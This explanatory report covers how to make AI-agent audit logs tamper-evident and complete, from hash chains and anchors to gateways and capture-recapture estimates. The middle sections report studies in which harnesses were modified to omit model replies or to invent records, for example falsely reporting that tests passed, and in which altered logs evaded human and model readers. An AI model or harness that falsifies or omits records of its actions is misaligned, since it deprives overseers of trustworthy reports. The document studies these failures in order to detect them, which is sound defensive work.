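If this matches the root the insurer now presents, the first four entries are unchanged. If the employee had edited entry 2 in the meantime, nobody could feasibly find a value of h<sub>567</sub> that would make the equation hold.

The proof is more complicated when the old log doesn't fill a complete branch. From three entries to seven, it consists of h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>, h<sub>12</sub> and h<sub>567</sub>. The auditor rebuilds the old root from h<sub>12</sub> and h<sub>3</sub>, then the new root from all four hashes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, work through both cases and give an upper limit of ⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries, or 21 hashes for a million entries.

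These proofs work only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident, however good its structure, and their design needs at least one auditor whom the log's keeper can't corrupt. If the insurer's auditor files the hourly hashes but never requests a consistency proof, a rewritten entry may go unnoticed until a customer disputes that claim.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to keep append-only public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A company that issues a certificate to the wrong person lets an impostor pose as a bank. Issuers submit certificates to the logs, where a bank can look for any in its name that it never ordered. Browsers can refuse certificates that aren't in any log. The log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt for each submission. If the log later can't produce an inclusion proof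 for that certificate, the holder can use the receipt as evidence against the log. The insurer could likewise give every customer a signed receipt for the entry that records the decision about them.

*Right to History* (2026) describes how the design spread from certificates to encryption keys and software modules, and applies it to the actions of AI agents. The design is still vulnerable to forks, in which a log shows different clients different views of itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can evade the audit this way, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

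### Testing the layers one at a time

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer contributes. Their recorder hashes and chains every event, gathers 100 events into a batch they call an epoch, and builds a Merkle tree with root M<sub>t</sub> over the batch. It then links the batches:

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

It anchors only the 32-byte R<sub>t</sub> and a reference to the previous batch. This reference makes it possible to detect the removal of a whole batch. Event contents stay in a separate, encrypted store, which also makes it easier to delete personal data without breaking the chain.

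They tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. A program generated the events, imitating an agent that does things such as read files, query databases and request approvals. The researchers then edited, deleted or reordered an event, or forked the log, at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Eight positions were spread through the log, and the other two were the last two events. Their verifier raised no false alarms, and the table shows how much of the tampering it detected and how much overhead recording added.

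| Configuration | Edits | Deletions | Reorderings | Forks | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| With the eight-field schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 |
| With anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 |

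The chain alone missed edits and deletions at one of the ten positions, the last event, because no later event refers to it. The 90% therefore depends on which positions were chosen and isn't a general detection rate. The Merkle layer caught these changes because the recorder had stored the hashes of all 100 events when it completed the batch, so an altered last event no longer matched its stored hash. Events in a batch that is still open don't have this protection.

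Forks went undetected in every configuration without an anchor, because each branch was internally consistent. To test whether anchors reveal forks, the researchers recorded and anchored one branch, recorded a second with a separate recorder, and compared the second with the first branch's anchors. Every forked batch had a different root from the anchored one.

These percentages apply to a fairly careless attacker. The chain could detect edits in the middle of the log only because the test left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who controlled the whole log would recompute those hashes and the stored Merkle hashes, and then only the anchor would detect the tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting the removal of the log's end after a break-in requires a copy on another machine. They ran the tampering tests only once, with one fixed stream of events. No layer reveals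 an action that never reached the recorder, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows that signatures and anchors can't close this gap.

### What the protection costs

The 48 microseconds and 512 bytes include the plain log's share, so the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to a typical event. One event in a hundred takes far longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to complete the batch and sign the anchor. The insurer's 200,000 entries a month would therefore need about 70 seconds of computing, including 60 for the slow events, which a live system could handle in the background. The researchers also replayed 38 events from real runs of a coding agent. The full system added about 14 microseconds to the plain log's 2.4, but the runs included no approvals or handovers between agents.

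Other measurements suggest that hashing takes little time. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports less than 15 microseconds for an update to a hash chain and about 102 microseconds for a digital signature, so signing entries in batches instead of one by one saves most of the time. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for a chained audit record, but its log is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that normally overwrites its oldest entries when full. An insurer that wanted a permanent record would also need time to write it to disk. Governed MCP's model-based check on whether an action is safe takes 358 milliseconds, roughly half a million times as long as the audit record.

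Aegis, a tool built by Nian and colleagues, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each action. This includes writing the record, extracting the text of the tool call, sending it to a separate service and back, looking for signs of danger, and applying the rules. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to produce its output. Nian and colleagues measured their own tool, and they call for independent replication.

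Anchoring is the only part that involves paying an outside party. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. They estimated the fees by measuring the work needed for 100 anchors on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices. With one anchor per 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. The insurer would pay about $4.60 a month at the lower rate, though these fees fluctuate.

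More frequent anchors cost more but shorten the time in which somebody can tamper undetected. The researchers assumed one event per second, so 100 events would take less than two minutes. The insurer logs 200,000 entries a month, or about one every 13 seconds, so 100 entries would take around 22 minutes on average and much longer at night. Anchoring after every ten events would cut the average to about two minutes and cost about $46 a month. Anchoring at fixed times is probably better still, because it limits the delay in quiet hours and makes a missing anchor easy to spot.

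### Choosing an anchor

A blockchain is one of several places for an anchor. With a signed digest, the keeper signs a summary of the log and delivers it to others. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in the company's cloud, protects its logs in a similar way. A timestamping authority is a service that signs a hash together with the time. A transparency log is a shared Merkle tree of the kind that Certificate Transparency uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare these options as follows:

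| Anchor | What an outsider has to trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Does it survive the keeper's failure? | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The keeper | Not applicable | No | None |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose key counts | If the keeper delivered it | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log | If others hold copies | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority | If others hold copies | Low |
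| Public blockchain | That the chain stays available and final | Nothing | Yes, but only the hash | Medium |

For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. The head of claims wants to know whether an employee changed an entry, and has no reason to suspect the company of deceiving itself. A signed digest is enough in a dispute with an intruder or an employee who lacks the key, but it fails when the accused party holds the key. They raise the same objection to CloudTrail when Amazon is a party to the dispute.

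Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when both parties accept the same auditor. The insurer is mostly in this position. Its contracts could name a timestamping authority, and a customer who disputes the €1,280 could check the entry against the authority's stamp. The customer would still have to trust the authority not to sign false dates. Haber and Stornetta linked their certificates because of this weakness. An authority that signs any hash it receives will also stamp both versions of a forked log, so the insurer would have to commit publicly to one numbered series of stamps to rule out forks.

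A public blockchain is worth its extra complexity when the parties never had a chance to agree on anybody to trust. For example, the insurer's agent might have obtained the e-bike valuation from another firm's agent that it found minutes earlier, with no contract between the firms, and each firm might now accuse the other of altering its log. But Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their recorder against any of the alternatives. The "nothing" in the table also needs some qualification, because a verifier has to know which account on the blockchain belongs to the insurer, and the insurer has to announce that separately. Otherwise the insurer could anchor two versions of its log from two accounts. The verifier also needs the entry itself and its Merkle proof, neither of which is on the blockchain. If the insurer loses its store of entries and nobody has a copy, the anchor still proves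 that a log existed on 3 March but can't show what was in it.

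## Does an intact log show everything that happened?

A payment that nobody recorded leaves no gap in a hash chain. The insurer can use its chain and anchors to show that nobody has altered the entries in its log (integrity), but not that the log includes every event it should (completeness). An intact entry can also be false, if the harness recorded something that never happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that financial auditors test separately for invented entries and missing ones. To find missing entries, they start from an independent source, such as a third party's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books.

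### Two histories that leave the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no method of reading the log can make up for the lack of an independent source. Suppose the insurer states that an adjuster approved every payment above €1,000 in March. An auditor has only the harness's log, which contains 1,500 such payments, each with an approval. Two histories fit this log:

- The agent made those 1,500 payments and no others above the limit, so the statement is true.
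- The agent also paid out €1,800 that no adjuster had approved, and the harness wrote no entry for it, so the statement is false.

The log and its hashes, signatures and anchors are identical in both histories, so any rule the auditor applies to them will return the same verdict in both. A sound rule, meaning one that never returns a wrong verdict, must therefore return "undecidable", because "confirmed" would be wrong in the second history and "refuted" would be wrong in the first.

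The proof assumes that the audited party, here the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave out an action but never invents one. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as the bank, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't control this writer or alter its records. Under these assumptions, nobody can confirm the statement if a violation could have happened without changing any independent record the auditor reads. If the auditor also has a bank statement that lists every payment from the claims account, the €1,800 appears there and the auditor can tell the two histories apart.

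The result concerns certainty, so an auditor may still have good reasons to think the second history unlikely, but those reasons must come from outside the log. Refuting the statement takes much less evidence than confirming it, because one unapproved payment is enough if the register of approvals is complete. If the register is incomplete, the adjuster may have approved the payment without the approval being recorded.

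### Entries that go missing in ordinary operation

Log entries can go missing by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that checks an agent's commands and appends each decision to a shared log file. When actions came one at a time, the log was complete. When several processes wrote at once, 9.66% of the records were lost with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Another 12 lines were only partly written. The software skipped malformed lines without a warning, so finding them took a separate check.

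Jing fixed the fault by letting only one process write at a time and forcing each entry onto the disk before continuing. No entries were then lost in five repetitions at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The tests ran on one computer, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to other systems. Still, an insurer that tested its log with one claim at a time would not find this kind of fault.

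Databases can lose entries too. Some have a faster setting, called asynchronous commit, in which the database reports an entry as saved before it is on the disk. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, crashed a database with this setting in five runs. The database lost the entries for seven decisions that the service had already sent to its clients, at least one in each run. Every hash chain still passed its check, because losing the latest entries only made the chain shorter. The insurer's hourly anchors would probably not reveal such a loss, since the crash destroys only the last few hundred milliseconds of entries, which are usually not yet covered by an anchor.

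### What harnesses leave out of their own records

The harness normally writes the record of an agent's run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who was not there can check that record. They began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for programming work. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote on its own, in one case with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept no such log.

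A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators checked some of the study's other findings about the frameworks but not this one. The audit also excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the log kept by aider, a programming agent, and modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a passage the model had never produced, reporting that all tests had passed. The hash chain worked as designed and passed its check in all 28 runs, because aider computed the hashes from the false text and nobody changed that text afterwards.

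SWE-agent, another programming agent, left tool calls out of its records even when unmodified. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This accounts for 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

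The refused calls never took effect, so these gaps are less serious than a missing payment, but they matter to an auditor who wants to know what an agent tried before it succeeded. The gaps also varied with the model. By a narrower count of only the records that would mislead a reader, SWE-agent produced 4 with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5, in 28 runs each. The insurer's log could therefore become less complete after the provider replaces the model, even if nobody changes the logging software.

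Across all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 records they had not altered were misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Nothing in a record showed whether it was misleading.

### Whether a careful reader notices

The researchers tested whether a reader can spot a false record. They changed 115 records in one place each, by removing, rewriting or adding a passage, and refined the changes until a model that saw both versions side by side could barely tell which was altered. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged the original and altered versions separately. Three people read each version, and the majority decided.

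| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Original records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, mainly because it also flagged so much unaltered material. Claude had the best balance between finding alterations and avoiding false alarms but still missed half of the alterations, and the human participants missed nearly two thirds.

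Omissions were especially hard to notice. Two of the models, Claude and DeepSeek, were asked directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither could reliably tell the difference. The invented passage was easier to catch because the record contained no test output to support it. Claude flagged it in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. Newer models may catch more of the alterations that leave an inconsistency in the record, but the two-histories argument applies to them too if an omission leaves none.

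The readers were much better at working out from the records what had gone wrong in the software. Claude identified the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The insurer could reasonably ask a model to find the cause of a wrong payment in the log, but it should not rely on the model to judge whether the log is complete.

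### Comparing the record with a second writer's

A second writer is a component or party outside the audited system that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at two points that a harness cannot avoid. One part logged every message between the harness and the model, and the other logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. The researchers call the result a ledger, and they compared it with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record had been invented or rewritten.

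In the most demanding test, the researchers fixed all the rules for this comparison before the runs. They ran three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5 and altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, all 19 inventions and 16 of 17 rewrites. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because those SWE-agent records were missing calls.

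Because a check that never flags anything would also produce no false alarms, the researchers compared unaltered records with the ledgers of other runs, and the check flagged every one. When they later added two more harnesses under the same rules, the check detected 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms.

An earlier test suggests how much tuning this comparison takes. The comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations in five record formats. But harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model, so the researchers had to list these exceptions. The check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions listed beforehand, and one when it used the full list. An insurer that installed such a check would probably also face false alarms at first.

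The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records. The original check missed 35 of the false entries, all of the same type. After a one-line repair between the two rounds, the check caught all 50 false entries in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

A harness might also give the model the same false information that it writes in its record, so that the log of messages contains the falsehood too. The researchers built a harness that reported failed software tests as passed, and it did so in 11 runs. The other half of the ledger exposed all 11 because it had logged each program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. Similarly, an insurer's harness might tell the agent that a transfer went through when the bank had rejected it. A log of what the model read would repeat the error,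 and only the bank's record would show the rejection.

The ledger also has gaps, since it includes a program's exit code but not always the program's output. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has no second copy of its wording. One of the two missed alterations was in such a result. The study also covered only five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, conditions very different from a year of processing insurance claims.

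Above all, the ledger is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it. An insurer that operates both the harness and the ledger could rewrite both. The company that runs the model may hold a third copy of the model calls. In the 84-run test, its copies matched the ledger byte for byte for all 708 calls, but for the two harnesses added later, it returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

The overhead was modest. Passing messages through the logging component added about 1.2 milliseconds per call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the records it checked, and 2.78 times in the form the researchers used.

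### A gateway that every action must pass

The insurer's bank already keeps a separate record of every transfer from the claims account, and an accountant can compare it with the agent's log each month. A transfer missing from the log suggests that the log is incomplete, while a logged payment missing from the bank's record suggests a false entry or a failed payment. This check takes little work, but it covers only decisions that move money. If the agent wrongly rejects a claim and the harness doesn't record it, the bank's record won't show the omission because there was no transfer.

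The insurer could cover rejections by routing every decision through a gateway, a separate component that passes each decision on to the claims system and keeps its own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends this for actions with serious consequences. The gateway's log is complete only if no decision can reach the claims system by another route, such as an old interface that someone forgot to switch off. The gateway must also record which program sent each request. In the paper's email example, the gateway's log lists one more email than the agent's log, and nobody can tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it.

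*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a stricter design that denies any action for which the infrastructure can't produce evidence. Muruaga assumes that no attacker has compromised the gateway, the service that applies the rules, or the evidence store.

Comparing two logs also requires a reliable way to match their entries. If the agent pays the same garage €640 twice in one day but only one payment is in its log, a comparison by date, amount and recipient might match that entry to both transfers. A shared reference number for each payment avoids this.

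### Recording before the action

A gateway can still lose entries in a crash, as Shaw's test with the faster database setting showed. The main system in that study is stricter. A service decides whether each tool call may run, and it saves the decision to a hash chain on disk before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error. The software that made the request can then either refuse to run the call (failing closed) or run it and leave a marker that no decision exists (failing open).

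Shaw ran this system 70 times while causing 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage. A separate program compared the 155,946 requests with the chain. It found no delivered decision missing, no decision recorded twice and no record without a request. The same program had detected the seven lost decisions in the test with the faster setting, so it could find losses.

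The chain contained decisions that did not reach the client in time. In 287 cases the client received no answer, and 4,548 decisions, or 3.6%, arrived after its two-second deadline. An entry made before an action therefore proves only that the service permitted the action, so the insurer also needs the second entry that, under Sharif's draft, should follow a payment.

This remedy assumes that the agent can't act without asking the service and that the disk keeps what it reports as saved. Shaw stopped the database in various ways but never cut the power. The product also fails open by default, so the insurer should configure it to fail closed for payments and accept that it can't pay anyone while the log is down.

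At low load, the server spent about 45% of its time per decision on saving the decision first. On the test laptop, one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became noticeable. The insurer needs far fewer, so the limit would hardly affect it.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in isolation and sign a statement that identifies the program. This is called attestation. A customer's lawyer could use it to verify that the insurer's recorder was the published version and not one modified to skip entries. The lawyer would have to trust the processor's manufacturer, but not the insurer's administrators.

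Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, groups trusted hardware with hash chains because both protect a log's integrity without establishing that it is complete. A genuine recorder might still have a fault, or an action might never reach it. SWE-agent, for example, dropped tool calls while running exactly as released. Attestation would have confirmed that it was the released version, but the calls would still have been missing.

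### Estimating what no log recorded

If several incomplete logs cover the same actions, their overlap gives some indication of how many actions all of them missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. With two logs, the basic estimate is:

N ≈ n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m

Here n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of actions in each log, m is the number in both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the harness's log lists 900 emails to customers, the mail server's log lists 800, and 720 are in both. The mail server's log therefore contains 80% of the emails in the harness's log. If it also contains 80% of all emails, there were 800 / 0.8 = 1,000. The two logs together list 980, so about 20 are in neither.

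The calculation assumes that an email missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. An outage that stops both logs at once violates this assumption and makes the estimate too low.

Theodoro tested a version of the method on replayed agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the components that forward the logs. The method gave a range intended to contain the true number of actions 95% of the time, and the range contained that number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. If those runs count as failures, the result no longer establishes that the method met the 90% target set beforehand.

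The estimate also depended on a third source, a record of the final state of the files and data the agent had worked on. Without it, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, probably because the outages affected the other two logs at the same time.

The method's output doesn't show when it has failed. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. Losing actions in blocks of twelve in a row reduced that rate to 56%. Matching entries by what the action did, without an exact identifier, reduced it from about 95% to 89% in one environment and 40% in another. To rule out such problems, the insurer would have to examine how its logs work.

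If one trusted counter numbers every action, the insurer can look for gaps in the numbers instead. In Theodoro's simulations, this method gave a narrower range than capture-recapture when entries went missing independently, but it failed when 5% of the actions never received a number. Neither method identifies the missing emails, so an insurer with an estimate of 20 would know that its log is incomplete but not which customers to contact.

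### Recovering information after a log is lost

Some information may survive in the text that agents produced. Nian and colleagues report on a technique that slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Somebody with the keys can later work out which agent wrote which part of a document. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the small units of text that models produce) to the right agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, it named the right agent in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

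The insurer would have to build this technique in before the log went missing. It might then learn which of several agents drafted a rejection letter. But the technique can't restore an altered record or show whether an agent followed a rule, so the insurer still couldn't tell whether an adjuster had approved the decision.

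## How do records make oversight and accountability possible?

Even if the insurer's log has all the necessary fields, an outside anchor and a bank statement that confirms every payment, the e-bike customer is still €720 short until somebody reads the log and acts on it.

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence and judging them. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

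Auditability alone isn't enough for accountability, especially under the stricter definition that Ojewale and colleagues use. They require identifiable people, somebody who can question them (such as a regulator or a court), and the possibility of consequences. The insurer's log can identify the employee who loaded the outdated contract terms, but questioning that employee and making the insurer pay the €720 would still require a body such as a court.

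### Which effects of a record have evidence behind them

People keep audit trails hoping to reconstruct events, assign responsibility, correct harm and deter carelessness. The evidence for reconstruction is fairly good, since the models Dai and colleagues tested could usually work out from an agent's log what had gone wrong.

There is much less evidence on responsibility. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows one agent requesting sensitive data but not which agent gave it the task, and they consider tracing requests across several agents largely unsolved. Their tests concern identifying which agent wrote a passage, which is not enough to hold the right person responsible.

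A hospital trial offers evidence on both correction and deterrence. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees whom a monitoring system had caught opening the records of patients they weren't treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night, saying it had identified the access and that such access violated privacy. It told the other 225 nothing. During the seven-month trial, 4 of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

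The system logged both groups, so the difference came from telling people that somebody had noticed. Because the trial had no group without logging, it can't show whether the log alone deterred anyone. It does show that a lot of misconduct continues when nobody acts on the log, since the unwarned employees committed 326 further violations, all of them on record. The hospital postponed all discipline until the trial ended, so the warning worked without immediate punishment.

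The result comes from one hospital, and one of the researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. It also concerns deliberate snooping, and 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first. An adjuster who approves claims without reading them properly may not realise it, and a warning might reduce inattention less than it reduces snooping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers some indirect support, noting that people's overreliance on automated systems appears to vary with accountability, among other things. The insurer could try the hospital's method by telling adjusters the same day about approvals they gave within a few seconds, but it would be guessing that the method works for them.

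### From records to a verdict

No record can settle a claim such as "our agent is safe". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed, which must be obtainable and have named writers
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The paper adapts this from professional assurance, where an accountant checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting the job. The auditor and the operator should agree on all four before anyone opens the records. Otherwise the operator could look at the results first and choose a month in which the agent behaved well.

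The paper allows three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action and that each one complied. It is *contradicted* if the records establish a single violation. When the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, the log that should contain the missing item must be complete for that period. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that was missing.

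The paper's worked example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. To make this auditable, the paper narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and tests them against version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission issued by a separate program called an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. The auditor asks for three logs: the agent's, the authorization server's, and that of the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass. The paper then varies the evidence:

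| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which allow emails to any address and include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | Email 19: the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway a delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash | This email complied, but the claim needs a match for every other email too |
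| C | Email 23: a user clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | Violation, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | Email 31: the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log has three emails and the gateway's has four; the fourth has no grant | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

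Email 23 settles the March claim, whatever happened with email 31 and the unexplained fourth email. The same standard would be harsh on the insurer, since one unapproved payment among 1,500 would contradict its claim. A financial auditor would consider materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to matter, but the paper deliberately leaves it out.

In State D, a careless or dishonest firm can benefit from losing the server's log, because auditors then can't decide whether a violation occurred, and an undecidable case looks better than a proven violation. The paper recommends that auditors report the lost log as a separate failing, but it leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a question. A regulator could reasonably make the firm bear it, since only the firm could have kept the log. The five states are a teaching example, and nobody has yet tested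 how well auditors reach correct verdicts with this method.

### A click and an approval

In State C, the user clicked to confirm the email, but that click doesn't count as authorization. The paper cites an IETF working group's draft on AI agent identity, which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". One weakness is that the agent's own interface wrote the record of the click, whereas neither the agent nor the team running it controls the authorization server.

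The other weakness is that a click may not specify what the person agreed to. Suppose the insurer's agent asks in a chat window, "Pay the e-bike claim?", and the adjuster clicks yes. The agent could then pay €1,280 to the customer or €1,820 to a stranger, and the entry for the click would be the same. An approval bound to exact arguments includes the sum and the account. The €1,820 payment would match no approval, and an auditor could see this without asking the adjuster what the chat window had displayed. The payment service could also check the payment against the approval before sending the money, and block it if they differ.

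An approval of this kind can cover several actions at once. *Auditable Claims* suggests that people approve a defined batch, partly because constant confirmation may make them less attentive. The adjuster could approve a list of twenty payments in one step, and an auditor could still check each sum and account. Neither a click nor a bound approval shows whether the adjuster understood the list.

### What a low override rate can mean

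Suppose the adjuster receives 1,500 large claims in March and changes the agent's proposal in 15 of them, an override rate of 1%. The trail would contain the same 15 overrides and 1,485 approvals whether the agent made 15 mistakes and the adjuster caught them all, or the agent made 60 and the adjuster missed 45.

Automation bias makes the worse explanation realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they thought well of AI.

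Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

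People also approve agents' actions that they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in three set-ups approved 40%, 46% and 67% of the permission prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. The participants who approved 67% had written their own permission rules beforehand. They saw only the actions that their rules referred to them, so the rules didn't necessarily make them more lenient.

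### What hospitals have learned from overridden alerts

Researchers have studied overrides in hospitals for more than twenty years. Prescribing software warns a doctor about, say, an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. A careless doctor clicks to override, whereas the insurer's adjuster, when careless, clicks to approve, but the override rate is hard to interpret in the same way.

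*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers who checked the cases judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For warnings about drug combinations alone, the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides from the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates and found that, even in this group, 68% were appropriate.

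Context explains much of the variation in how often doctors override alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process the drugs. Emergency doctors overrode it 4% of the time and rheumatologists 57%. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and only about 4% of the rest, so the rheumatologists' higher rate probably reflects their patients' history more than carelessness.

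Doctors may also override an alert because they plan to act on it later. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of these cases, they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The alert's own record doesn't show whether they did. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, examined whether general access logs could show what doctors did after opening an alert. The insurer could use such logs to check whether an adjuster opened the contract before approving a payment.

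Dismissing an alert is sometimes sensible because the alert is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning that was meant for staff admitting patients to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, report that a Canadian hospital's system displayed 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and that staff overrode 98% of them. The researchers checked 57 overrides by hand and found that the log had recorded every one correctly, but it did not show how many of the overrides were mistakes.

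Few researchers measure those mistakes. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only 3 of 22 systematic reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate, although studies often treat the override rate as a sign of fatigue. They propose to measure fatigue as a lasting fall from a baseline rate of appropriate responses. They also suggest comparing types of alert. If doctors dismiss every type equally often, they have probably stopped reading the alerts. A high rate of wrong overrides for one type suggests that its design is poor or that doctors underestimate that risk.

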